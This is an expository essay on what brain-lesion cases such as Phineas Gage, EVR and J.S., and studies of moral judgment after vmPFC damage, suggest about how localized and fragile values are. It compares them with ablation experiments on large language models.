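# What brain injury shows about how localized and fragile values are, in people and in AI systems

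## Lesion studies, and what "localized" and "fragile" mean

Some people lose much of their concern for others after damage to a small part of the brain. They become callous, tactless or reckless, but they keep a normal IQ and reason and speak about as well as before. Neurologists have studied such patients since the nineteenth century, when an iron rod passed through the head of the railway foreman Phineas Gage.

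The cases are evidence about whether concern for others depends on a particular part of the brain, how much damage it takes to change that concern, and whether a person can lose it without losing intelligence. Similar questions arise for AI systems, which also learn whatever values they have and store them in physical form. The evidence from brain injury is older, but it is easy to misread.

### The brain areas and how damage arises

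The area that comes up most often is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes. Damage there usually extends into the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The vmPFC has no agreed border. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) notes that a "vmPFC lesion" may cover several anatomical areas in one patient and an overlapping but different set in the next. The amygdala, which takes part in fear and other emotional reactions, and the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, lie deep in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head. White matter, made of bundles of long nerve fibres, connects all these regions, so an injury that cuts a bundle can disable a region without damaging the region itself.

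A lesion is an area of damaged tissue, and a focal lesion is confined to one area. Researchers cannot inflict lesions on people, so they study those left by disease, accidents and surgery, and the damage differs with the cause. A tumour growing from the membranes under the frontal lobes, and the operation to remove it, often leave stable damage on both sides, but the tumour grows slowly, so the surrounding brain has time to adapt. A stroke causes sudden damage, usually on one side. When an aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of an artery) bursts, the injury may be diffuse, and the metal clip used to close the artery interferes with later scans. Blows to the head tear fibres far from the visible wound, so damage to the vmPFC may explain little of a change in character after a car crash, even when a scan shows a hole there. Epilepsy surgery leaves clean edges, but the tissue surgeons remove has often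 been abnormal for a long time, as Fellows (2012) points out in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*.

### What a lesion shows that a scan cannot

A functional brain scan tracks changes in blood oxygen while a healthy person does a task. It can show that an area is active during the task, but not that the task requires it. Fellows gives the example of a gambler at a blackjack table who is working out the odds, imagining the winnings and feeling a pounding heart all at once. An active area might be needed for the decision, or it might only raise the heart rate. Researchers can find out which by studying patients with damage to that area. If these patients choose normally but their hearts no longer race, the area is not necessary for choosing.

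Finding that an area is necessary for an ability means only that damage there is enough to impair it. Damage elsewhere may do the same, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* states. A lesion may also cut fibres that pass through the area on their way between two others, in which case the grey matter at the site had nothing to do with the loss.

Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., is the best-known single case in the study of memory. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* describes how the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both of Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories, although he could still hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* reports that tests found no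 deficit in his abstract thinking, perception or reasoning. It also reports that all eight patients in the 1957 report on his case who had lost the hippocampus on both sides had a similar severe memory loss.

A single case like Molaison's is convincing because no healthy adult forgets on that scale. But healthy people vary widely in kindness and self-control, so a callous patient may have been callous before the injury. Studying groups of patients reduces the risk of this mistake but doesn't remove it. As Fellows describes, even if a large sample of people with frontal head injuries turns out to be impulsive, the injuries may have made them so, or impulsive people may have more accidents.

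A good group study therefore compares vmPFC patients with two other groups. The first is healthy people of similar age and education, who provide a baseline for normal performance. The second is patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. They have also been through serious illness, hospital stays and medication, so those experiences are unlikely to explain a deficit that appears only in the vmPFC group. Ideally, the patients in the second group all have damage to the same region, so the study can also test what that region does.

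Lesion-symptom mapping compares patients by where their brains are damaged instead of assigning them to groups beforehand. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Software aligns every patient's scan to a standard brain divided into small cubes (voxels). For each voxel, it compares the test scores of patients whose lesion includes that voxel with the scores of those whose lesion spares it, then corrects for the thousands of comparisons and for the overall size of each lesion. The resulting map shows where damage is associated with poor performance.

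Lesion maps can't always show which regions a function depends on. Strokes follow the arteries, so some regions are nearly always damaged together, and no statistical test can then separate their contributions. Maps can also miss regions when a deficit appears only if two are both damaged, because every patient with damage to just one performs normally and so counts as evidence against that region's involvement. Methods that map connections, such as lesion network mapping, are meant to recover some of what the voxel-by-voxel approach misses.

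### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is a pattern in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. The following invented example uses two tests scored out of 100, one of solving logical puzzles and one of noticing that a remark has hurt someone's feelings.

| | Logical puzzles | Noticing hurt feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy average | 90 | 90 |
| Patient A | 90 | 45 |
| Patient B | 45 | 90 |

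Patient A alone gives a single dissociation. This could mean that noticing hurt feelings depends on separate machinery, but the scores fit equally well if the social test is just harder. Suppose both tests draw on one general capacity. A normal score on the puzzles requires only half of it, while the social test requires all of it, and the social score falls in proportion to what is missing. A lesion that destroys half the capacity would then produce exactly 90 on the puzzles and 45 on the social test, without damaging anything specifically social.

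*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley, who found that destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze. The habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50 per cent. A researcher who saw only one rat with 30 per cent damage might have wrongly inferred that the destroyed region was specialized for complex mazes.

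In 1955, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed solving this problem with a second patient, like B, who has a lesion in a different place and the reverse pattern of scores. Together, A and B form a double dissociation, and a single capacity cannot explain this particular one. If both tests relied on the same capacity, A's better score on the puzzles would mean that A had more of it left. A should then do at least as well as B on the social test, whichever test is harder, but A does much worse.

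A similar pattern of scores would be much weaker evidence for separate systems. If A had scored 85 on the puzzles and 65 on the social test, and B had scored 20 and 40, each patient would still do better on a different test, but A would beat B on both. Damage to a single capacity could produce these scores if puzzle scores held up under mild damage and then collapsed, while social scores declined steadily. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, treats this pattern as a "resource artefact" and warns against taking it as evidence of separate systems.

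Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate systems. Davies argues that this conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation could overturn. Artificial neural networks have supplied some rival explanations. Bullinaria discusses a network that David Plaut and Tim Shallice trained to read words aloud by way of their meanings. Cutting connections in one place mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and cutting them in another mainly impaired concrete ones. Both kinds of word used both places, to different degrees, so neither place was a module for either kind. Very small networks also produce spurious double dissociations, because each unit contributes so much that removing it has erratic effects. Those dissociations faded as Bullinaria and Nick Chater spread the same task over more units.

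Patients with normal IQ but altered conduct show only a single dissociation, which might arise simply because decent conduct in an unstructured world demands more than an intelligence test does. Stronger evidence that conduct and reasoning depend on different brain areas would include patients with the opposite pattern, whose reasoning suffers after damage elsewhere but who still treat other people well. A mapping study of 344 patients, which Schneider and Koenigs review, provides partial support. Poor choices in a gambling game were associated mostly with vmPFC damage, and poor scores on tests of mental control with damage to other frontal areas. This separates one kind of decision-making from mental control, but it doesn't test moral conduct directly.

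### Localized, fragile, separable, recoverable

A system's value implementation is the physical machinery, in a brain or an AI model, that makes its values guide its judgments and actions. Descriptions of values as "located in" the vmPFC or "easily destroyed" conflate several properties that this machinery might have. A function is *localized* if it depends on a small, identifiable part of the system, and *fragile* if a small disturbance changes it greatly. It is *separable* if it can change or disappear while general ability remains, and *recoverable* if it can return after a loss, whether through healing, relearning or another part taking over.

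A localized function can be robust. A right-handed person normally lifts a cup with the right hand but can use the left if the right is injured. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* uses this example to illustrate degeneracy, neuroscientists' term for having more than one way to reach the same result. Similarly, *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* notes that readers who can no longer recognise whole words may still read regularly spelled ones aloud by sounding them out. The habit of running Lashley's complex maze, by contrast, had no particular location in the cortex, yet it was easier to disrupt than the simple-maze habit.

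A function can be localized and fragile without being separable from others. A small stroke in the upper brainstem can put a person into a coma, but every other ability is lost along with wakefulness. Conversely, depression after a stroke can affect someone whose reasoning is intact, yet mapping studies have not agreed on any site for it. Moore and colleagues suspect that looking for a site is a mistake and that genes and life events explain more than the location of the damage does.

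Molaison's ability to form new memories was localized and separable, and he never regained it. Sight in one eye is similarly fragile and unrecoverable, since cutting the optic nerve, which is only a few millimetres thick, ends it permanently. General anaesthesia, by contrast, suspends nearly every mental ability together and wears off within hours, so the loss is recoverable but not separable.

Recovery also affects what a lesion study measures. Most patients improve with time, and many studies test them months or years after the injury. Fellows observes that deficits that last this long may show which regions the brain needs to recover a function, and these may not be all the regions it normally uses.

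### Weights, training and ablation

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The numbers it uses in this computation, often many billions of them, are called weights, and they start out random. In pretraining, a program runs the network on enormous quantities of text, measures the error of its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The same weights come to encode grammar, facts and habits of tone. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data, such as examples of helpful answers and polite refusals, and developers shape much of a model's conduct at this stage. Everything that guides the model's conduct is either in its weights or in the text it is processing.

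Ablation is the AI counterpart of a lesion. A researcher sets some weights, or the output of some component, to zero and observes what changes. This avoids several problems of human studies because the researcher can choose the site, undo the damage, and compare the damaged model with an intact copy that shows how it behaved before.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion weights each by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one component at a time to zero. They then scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Every type of symptom they looked for appeared, but in proportions largely unlike those in human patients. Larger models were more robust, and in one with seven billion weights, damage confined to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms.

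Models look much more fragile when the damage is deliberately chosen. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked a model's neurons (its individual computing units) by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then silenced them, starting with the most reactive. In Gemma-7B, which also has about seven billion weights, silencing three neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. The collapse was sudden. When they asked a 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron silenced, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three.

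Fragility therefore depends on the disturbance. A model that still works after losing much of a layer can fail when three well-chosen units are removed. Fragility also differs between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that disabling five neurons was enough to silence one model that handles images and text, while another required at least 1,200. Like the brainstem, these critical neurons support everything else, so localized damage to them has general effects. This doesn't show that language is located in them.

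More selective damage is possible. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model speak like a patient with a chosen type of aphasia. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, though the sets for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably. Such a search finds one set of components whose loss is enough to cause the deficit, but losing other sets might also cause it, as with brain lesions. Roll and colleagues caution that ablating a component by zeroing it can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, so they treat the resulting symptoms as the results of a stress test of the model, not as a description of what the component normally does.

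## Patients whose conduct changed while their intelligence did not

The belief that brain damage can change a person's character without affecting their intelligence rests largely on a few well-known patients. None of their cases has everything a convincing case needs: a reliable account of what the person was like before the injury, thorough tests afterwards, and some reason to attribute the change to the damage rather than to the many other things that change in a patient's life at the same time.

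### Phineas Gage

Gage was 25 and led a gang that blasted rock for a railway at Cavendish, Vermont. On 13 September 1848 a charge went off while he was packing it down with an iron rod over a metre long and about six kilograms in weight. The rod entered his left cheek, passed through the front of his brain and left through the top of his skull. He spoke within minutes. Over the following weeks a local doctor, John Harlow, treated him for an infection that nearly killed him.

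Most of what is known about Gage's character comes from Harlow, whose 1848 report was mainly about Gage's survival. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, pick out its few hints of a changed mind. Gage was "very childish", he walked a long way in the cold without an overcoat, and he would not have sold some pebbles from a river bed for $1,000. All of this happened in the first ten weeks after his injury, when he had recently been delirious and comatose.

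The famous description of Gage appeared in 1868, 20 years after the accident and eight years after his death. In *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, Harlow wrote that the railway contractors had refused to take back their best foreman because his mind had changed so much. Gage had become fitful, profane, stubborn and disrespectful, and he dropped each plan almost as soon as he had made it. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow gives this description in his account of Gage's visit to him in April 1849, seven months after the accident.

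Henry Bigelow, professor of surgery at Harvard, examined Gage in Boston about a year after the accident and found him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Loring and Meador trace his disagreement with Harlow partly to their training. Harlow had learned about phrenology, which assigned each trait of character to its own part of the brain, while Bigelow came from a school that denied such specialization. Bigelow's version prevailed at first. Of 14 references to Gage in American medical journals before 1868, 11 relied on Bigelow and none described any change in conduct. For two decades, then, doctors cited Gage as evidence against localization.

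Gage's later life doesn't fit the picture of a ruined man. Harlow reports that he worked in a livery stable in New Hampshire for about a year and a half, then left in 1852 for Chile, where he looked after horses and often drove a heavy six-horse coach. Kean (2023), in *Everything You Know About Phineas Gage Is Wrong*, writes that he held that job for seven years. It probably required him to control each horse separately, collect fares, and remember the bends and drops of a mountain road, though much of this is inferred from how coaching worked at the time. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, quotes historical research in which a doctor who knew Gage in Chile found "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". The doctor had not known Gage before the accident and so could not compare, but would probably have noticed habitual lying or violence. Harlow describes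 Gage drifting from one job to another only in the last months of his life, after epileptic seizures had begun.

Later writers added to Harlow's account. Schleim assessed 25 scientific articles that discuss Gage, from a search covering 1994 to 2020. Thirteen described him as having psychopathic traits such as frequent lying, insulting people or violence, and only four mentioned that he had found work again and led a fairly stable life. Harlow describes no theft, assault or cruelty, and reports that Gage grew very fond of children, horses and dogs, and entertained his nephews and nieces with invented adventures. Kean recounts that some neuroscientists have treated these stories as a symptom of frontal lobe damage.

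Even Gage's early rudeness has other possible explanations. Schleim mentions the psychological shock of the accident, Gage's disfigured face and how people may have reacted to it, and the severe infection.

Gage is also a poor example of preserved intelligence. Harlow called him "a child in his intellectual capacity" and concluded that his intellect was "decidedly impaired". No standardized tests existed at the time, and no doctor examined his brain after his death. Harlow believed that the right half was undamaged, but a modern reconstruction cited by Loring and Meador places the damage on both sides. The case is good evidence that a man can survive such an injury and work for years afterwards, but weak evidence of a lasting moral change.

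### EVR and "acquired sociopathy"

In 1975 the physicians Dietrich Blumer and Frank Benson described several patients who had become apathetic, irritable, uninhibited and brash after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex. According to Schneider and Koenigs, standard tests showed little or no intellectual loss that could explain their behaviour. Blumer and Benson called the condition "pseudopsychopathy", after psychopathy, a disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of empathy, impulsiveness and irresponsibility.

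The patient EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, is much better documented than Gage. He was a successful accountant and company comptroller, with a long marriage and a reputation for prudence. When his personality began to change, doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it when he was 35, and the operation left damage to the underside and lower inner surface of both lobes.

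He went back to work three months later, but he was disorganized. According to Loring and Meador, he left his job to go into a building business with a former colleague their employer had fired, and lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him, usually for lateness and disorganization. His wife left him, and he moved in with his parents. He remarried, divorced again, and then considered marrying a woman 14 years older. He hoped to persuade her to back a luxury travel business in which he would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

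He could also spend a whole day shaving and washing his hair. Before buying something minor, he compared brands, prices and methods of purchase at length. He refused to throw away dead houseplants, five broken television sets or 15 cigarette lighters.

He did very well on tests. Two years after surgery, he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ (for puzzles and other tasks that depend less on words) of 108 and a memory quotient of 140, on scales where the average is 100. He also passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which clinicians often use to detect frontal lobe damage. In this test, the person must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when the examiner changes it. A personality questionnaire showed nothing unusual. After one evaluation, clinicians attributed his difficulties to emotional problems and suggested psychotherapy.

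EVR's career makes it hard to argue that he had always been like this, and his scores are the best evidence from the famous cases that tested intelligence can survive such damage. His case isn't unique. Schneider and Koenigs cite a larger group of patients with vmPFC damage on both sides who reliably showed blunted emotion, irritability, poor decisions and tactlessness. But EVR's personality had begun to change before the operation, so it isn't clear how much of the later trouble came from the tumour and how much from its removal.

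Researchers also disagree about whether "sociopathy" is the right word for EVR. Damasio introduced the term "acquired sociopathy" because of this case. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, explain that he meant it for people who met the psychiatric criteria for sociopathic disorder after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Those criteria included recklessness about other people's safety and lack of remorse, but also "defective planning", so bad planning alone could bring a patient closer to the diagnosis. Schneider and Koenigs apply the term to EVR. Loring and Meador do not, and reserve it for patients who steal or attack people. EVR's manners and temper remained appropriate, and he harmed himself more than anyone else.

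### J.S., who became violent

The term fits J.S. much better. He was an electrical engineer in his fifties who arrived at hospital in November 1996 with an injury to the right side of his forehead. A relative described him as a quiet, rather withdrawn man who had never been aggressive, and he had no psychiatric history. Scans showed damage to the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and to the left temporal lobe, almost certainly including the amygdala.

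At a rehabilitation hospital he wounded a member of staff and threw furniture at people. A small change in his routine could set him off. Once he kept pushing a patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He never expressed regret for hitting nurses, and said others had provoked him, for example by being too slow.

Blair and Cipolotti gave J.S. a long series of tests and compared him with C.L.A., a patient who also had severe problems with planning and mental control but behaved normally towards other people. In one test, adapted from the gambling game used with vmPFC patients, players draw cards from four packs, two of which pay large wins but lose the player money overall. Another, the Stroop test, measures whether a person can suppress a habitual response, typically by asking them to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the social tests, J.S.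 heard or read short stories and had to say what a character would feel, or whether the behaviour described was appropriate.

| | J.S. | C.L.A. |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal IQ | 98 | 96 |
| Cards drawn from the losing packs (of 100) | 24 | 95 |
| Stroop test | passed | failed |
| Stories about fear understood (of 9) | 1 | 8 |
| Stories about anger understood (of 10) | 0 | 10 |
| Breaches of social norms recognized (of 11) | 1 | 11 |

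J.S. did better than C.L.A. on the cards and the Stroop test but far worse on the social tests. This double dissociation suggests that J.S. had a specifically social deficit, and that severe problems with planning and control don't by themselves make a person violent or callous. Two patients are a small basis for these conclusions, and J.S.'s probable amygdala damage makes it hard to attribute the deficit to the frontal lobes alone.

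J.S. could say what other people were thinking, and he recognized happiness and sadness in the stories. He also said that all 18 offences Blair and Cipolotti described to him were wrong, but he rated breaches of convention, such as talking in class, almost as serious as hitting someone. Blair and Cipolotti propose that healthy people hold back partly because they expect others to be angry, and that J.S. either no longer formed this expectation or could no longer use it to restrain himself.

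J.S. had average intelligence after his injury, but it had probably fallen. His IQ before the injury, estimated from a reading test, was 123, while his measured scores afterward were 98 for verbal IQ and 92 for performance IQ. He also named pictures very poorly, failed the card-sorting test that EVR had passed, and guessed that a pint of milk weighed seven pounds. His case is therefore strong evidence that brain damage can remove concern for others, but weak evidence that it can do so without affecting general ability.

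### A tumour that grew back

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had developed a sexual interest in children and made advances to his stepdaughter. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he arrived at hospital with a headache, leered at the nurses and talked about raping his landlady. Doctors found an egg-sized tumour in the right orbitofrontal region. The behaviour stopped after surgeons removed the tumour and returned when it grew back.

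A change seen only once has many possible causes. If a man's conduct gets worse while a tumour grows, he might also have started drinking, or his marriage might be failing. If he improves after surgery, the operation may have helped, but so may his arrest or the prospect of prison. Medication is another possible cause in this case. Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues (2021), in *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders*, list medroxyprogesterone, a hormone drug that can lower male sex drive, among the medicines the patient took.

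The relapse makes most of these explanations less likely. To explain the whole history, another cause would have to appear with the tumour, disappear when surgeons removed it and return when it regrew. The schoolteacher also serves as his own comparison, since his genes, upbringing and earlier life were the same throughout. Gage, EVR and J.S. each changed only once, so their cases don't provide this kind of evidence. The schoolteacher could still have relapsed for some other reason at the time the tumour regrew, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

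The tumour caused the behaviour, but it may have done so either by creating a new desire or by weakening his control over one he already had. Burns told CBS News that the tumour might have "released some pre-existing urges". Scarpazza and colleagues report that he was disinhibited but his moral reasoning was spared, which fits a loss of control somewhat better than a new desire. The tumour also made his handwriting illegible, impaired his balance and caused incontinence.

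The case also does not show that sexual restraint is located in the orbitofrontal cortex. Scarpazza and colleagues collected 19 published cases of people who first showed sexual behaviour towards children after the onset of a brain disorder. The damage was in very different places, including the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the hippocampus. Several of the patients had also become hypersexual or impulsive in general.

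A tumour can also disturb the tissue around it, so its effects may differ from those of losing the region. Loring and Meador describe the case of K.M., who fractured his skull at 16, developed epilepsy and became violent and destructive. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes. Afterwards K.M. became considerate and good-humoured, his relatives said he was his old self again, and he later served in the army. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, although the second test used a different version and practice may have helped him on another test. Donald Hebb, who studied him with Penfield, argued that a small area of diseased tissue can do more harm than the clean removal of a larger area. The schoolteacher's tumour may likewise have caused trouble by disturbing working tissue nearby, which would explain why his behaviour could return to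 normal.

### What intelligence tests leave out

With a verbal IQ of 120, EVR should have seen that his business plans were poor. Part of the explanation is that intelligence tests measure only some of the abilities people need in daily life. The examiner chooses the problem, explains the rules and says when to begin, and there is usually one correct answer. Someone running a household or a business has to decide which problems to work on, in what order, and when to stop. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* (2004) notes that patients who behave badly around other people may also perform normally, or nearly so, on tests designed for frontal lobe damage.

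Researchers therefore designed less structured tasks. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) sent patients to a shopping centre with errands of varying difficulty, some of which involved dealing with other people. Schneider and Koenigs describe how three patients with frontal damage worked inefficiently and broke the rules. The patients' damage extended beyond the vmPFC, but a later study using the same task linked these problems specifically to that area.

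Other tasks gave similar results. When asked to draw up a financial plan, vmPFC patients had trouble finding workable solutions and a realistic way to save money. In a simulated apartment search, they took longer than healthy people and found fewer feasible choices. In 2017 researchers asked patients how they would handle awkward situations, such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay. The vmPFC patients thought of fewer valid options than the comparison groups for both social and non-social problems.

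"Intact intelligence" is too broad a description of these patients. They can often still solve well-defined problems but have trouble managing open-ended ones. This dissociation is real and surprising, but it is narrower than a split between morality and reason. If vmPFC damage makes it hard to deal with an unpaid restaurant bill, some apparent moral failings may come from difficulty with practical problems.

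### Lost values, or lost judgment and self-control

These cases separate conduct from intelligence less clearly than their reputation suggests, because no patient combined EVR's test scores with J.S.'s cruelty. EVR had the best scores but showed the least sign of having stopped caring about other people. J.S. showed the clearest loss of concern, but his IQ had probably fallen by at least 25 points.

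The evidence about Gage points mostly to a loss of self-control. His swearing, impatience and abandoned plans were failures of restraint and persistence, and his affection for children and animals is hard to reconcile with a general loss of feeling. His years of routine work in Chile suggest that these failures were largely temporary.

J.S. is harder to classify. *The roles of orbital frontal cortex in the modulation of antisocial behavior* (Blair, 2004) distinguishes reactive aggression, a response to frustration or threat, from instrumental aggression, a means of getting something, and links the orbitofrontal cortex to control of the reactive kind. J.S.'s violence was mostly reactive, whereas people with lifelong psychopathy also attack others for gain. This suggests a failure of control more than a new set of aims. But a person who merely lacked restraint would be expected to regret his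 violence afterwards, and J.S. felt no remorse once he had calmed down. Poor control also doesn't explain why he went on pushing the screaming woman, which Blair and Cipolotti believe he did for entertainment.

It is hard to find a moral value that EVR had clearly lost. He answered examiners' questions about ethical problems sensibly, and his worst decisions were mainly imprudent. Blair and Cipolotti, though interested in the social effects of orbitofrontal damage, attribute his bankruptcy to a more general problem with planning or making decisions.

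That problem may lie in how the brain assigns value to options of any kind. Schneider and Koenigs review experiments in which vmPFC patients were less consistent than other people in choosing between foods, colours or famous faces. A consistent person who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums will also prefer apples to plums, but these patients broke this pattern more often. In another experiment, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. They also gave less weight to delayed rewards, and when asked to imagine their own future, they thought of events closer to the present. Someone with these difficulties could keep all of his moral beliefs and still ruin his marriage or career, because he could no longer weigh what mattered to him against more immediate options. A problem with assigning value would also explain why EVR could spend so long deciding between brands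 of something he hardly needed.

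## How brain damage changes judgments about moral dilemmas

EVR answered examiners' questions about ethical problems sensibly, and J.S. said every offence he heard about was wrong. Such questions may be too easy to reveal a subtler change in moral judgment. In the 2000s researchers began giving patients harder ones, in which someone can save several lives only by harming another person.

The best-known examples come from the trolley problem, a puzzle devised by philosophers. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people would turn the trolley, but far fewer would push, although both acts kill one person and save five. Psychologists call the choice that saves more lives "utilitarian", after the theory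 that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, counting everyone equally. They call a refusal "deontological", after theories that some acts violate a duty even if they would do more good than harm.

### Patients with vmPFC damage

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain. Tumour surgery had caused the damage in two, and burst aneurysms in the other four. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Two had low scores for general memory (59 and 74, against an average of 100), and a third scored outside the normal range on two tests of mental control, so not all of them had a fully intact intellect.

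All six patients had weak skin conductance responses to disturbing or erotic pictures. These responses are small changes in sweating that accompany emotion. A psychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses used interviews and relatives' reports to rate the patients' capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Five were severely impaired in all three. The study compared the six with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage spared the regions thought to matter for emotion.

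Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered a yes-or-no question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, such as one about which path to take with a turnip harvester. Eleven were "impersonal" moral scenarios, which involved acts such as turning the trolley or keeping the cash from a lost wallet. The other 21 were "personal" and involved acts such as pushing someone off the bridge. Ten other people rated how emotional the acts were from 1 to 7. The personal acts averaged 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

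The vmPFC patients answered the non-moral and impersonal questions much as the other groups did. Koenigs and colleagues classed eight of the personal scenarios as low-conflict because almost everyone in the comparison groups rejected the proposed action. The vmPFC patients also said no to all eight. In one, a driver finds an injured man by the road and could leave him there to avoid getting blood on the car's leather seats.

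The groups differed on the remaining 13 scenarios. People within the comparison groups disagreed about these, and healthy people took longer to answer them. In one, the captain of a damaged submarine can make the oxygen last long enough to save the crew only by shooting a dying sailor. In another, a parent must smother a baby to save a group of people. The odds that a vmPFC patient would endorse the harm in these scenarios were 4.70 times those for healthy people and 5.38 times those for patients with other brain damage.

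Although these odds ratios are about five, the patients endorsed harm only roughly twice as often as healthy people. The odds of a yes are the number of yes answers divided by the number of no answers. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), which later used the same scenarios, reports that the six patients said yes 70.5 per cent of the time on average. Their odds were therefore 70.5 divided by 29.5, or about 2.4. Dividing by the odds ratio of 4.70 gives odds of about 0.51 for the healthy group, which corresponds to saying yes about 34 per cent of the time.

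The study had only six patients, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The difference from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance, and the patients varied widely. But in each of the 13 scenarios, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group said yes, so a few unusual scenarios cannot explain the result.

### Replications, and the missing skin response

An Italian group independently found the same pattern. Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, compared seven vmPFC patients with 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to call personal violations acceptable and decided more quickly, but they answered impersonal and non-moral dilemmas normally. Koenigs and colleagues had asked people what they would do, which is partly a prediction about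 oneself, whereas this study asked what was acceptable. Patients with vmPFC damage gave unusual answers to both questions.

Koenigs and colleagues had measured emotional responses to pictures, not to the dilemmas themselves. In *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) recorded skin conductance while people considered the dilemmas. Participants in the comparison groups showed a response before they endorsed a personal violation, but vmPFC patients did not. Healthy people with stronger responses endorsed harm less often. This correlation can't prove that the bodily response holds people back, but together with the lack of response in the patients, it makes that explanation more plausible.

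Later work mostly agrees, although much of it involves less localized damage. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites ten studies in which people with vmPFC damage, frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia endorsed harm more often in high-conflict dilemmas. One of these, *Atypical moral judgment following traumatic brain injury* (Martins, Faísca and colleagues, 2012), tested 29 people with frontal head injuries and 41 healthy people. The patients said yes more often to all ten personal dilemmas, significantly so for six. But 18 of the patients had damage mainly in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper, outer side of the frontal lobes, and only 11 in the orbitofrontal or medial areas. Damage from head injuries also usually extends beyond what is visible, so this result supports a link with the frontal lobes more than with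 the vmPFC specifically.

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes and changes personality early on, produces a different pattern. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, these patients endorsed more harm than healthy people in low-conflict dilemmas, where all of Koenigs and colleagues' patients had rejected it. The systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026) notes that the study had only 13 patients. Those who endorsed more harm tended to have less grey matter in the vmPFC, but the disease also affects many other areas. Damage limited to the vmPFC in adulthood may therefore be too small to change the easier judgments. However, people whose vmPFC was injured before the age of 18 also endorse more self-serving harm, according to the University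 of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

### Failed attempts to harm

Trolley problems are far from ordinary life, and they force people to choose between two bad outcomes. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) instead asked people to judge what somebody else had done in an everyday setting. Nine vmPFC patients, seven patients with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

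The scenarios varied what a person believed and what actually happened. For example, a woman puts a white powder in a friend's coffee:

| She believes it is | It is really | vmPFC patients' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Sugar | Normal |
| Sugar | Poison | Normal |
| Poison | Poison | Normal |
| Poison | Sugar | Too lenient |

The patients differed from the other groups only in how they judged failed attempts to harm someone. All nine judged a failed attempt more permissible than an accident that caused harm. Healthy adults usually judge failed attempts at least as harshly as accidents, and even young children tend to condemn failed attempts.

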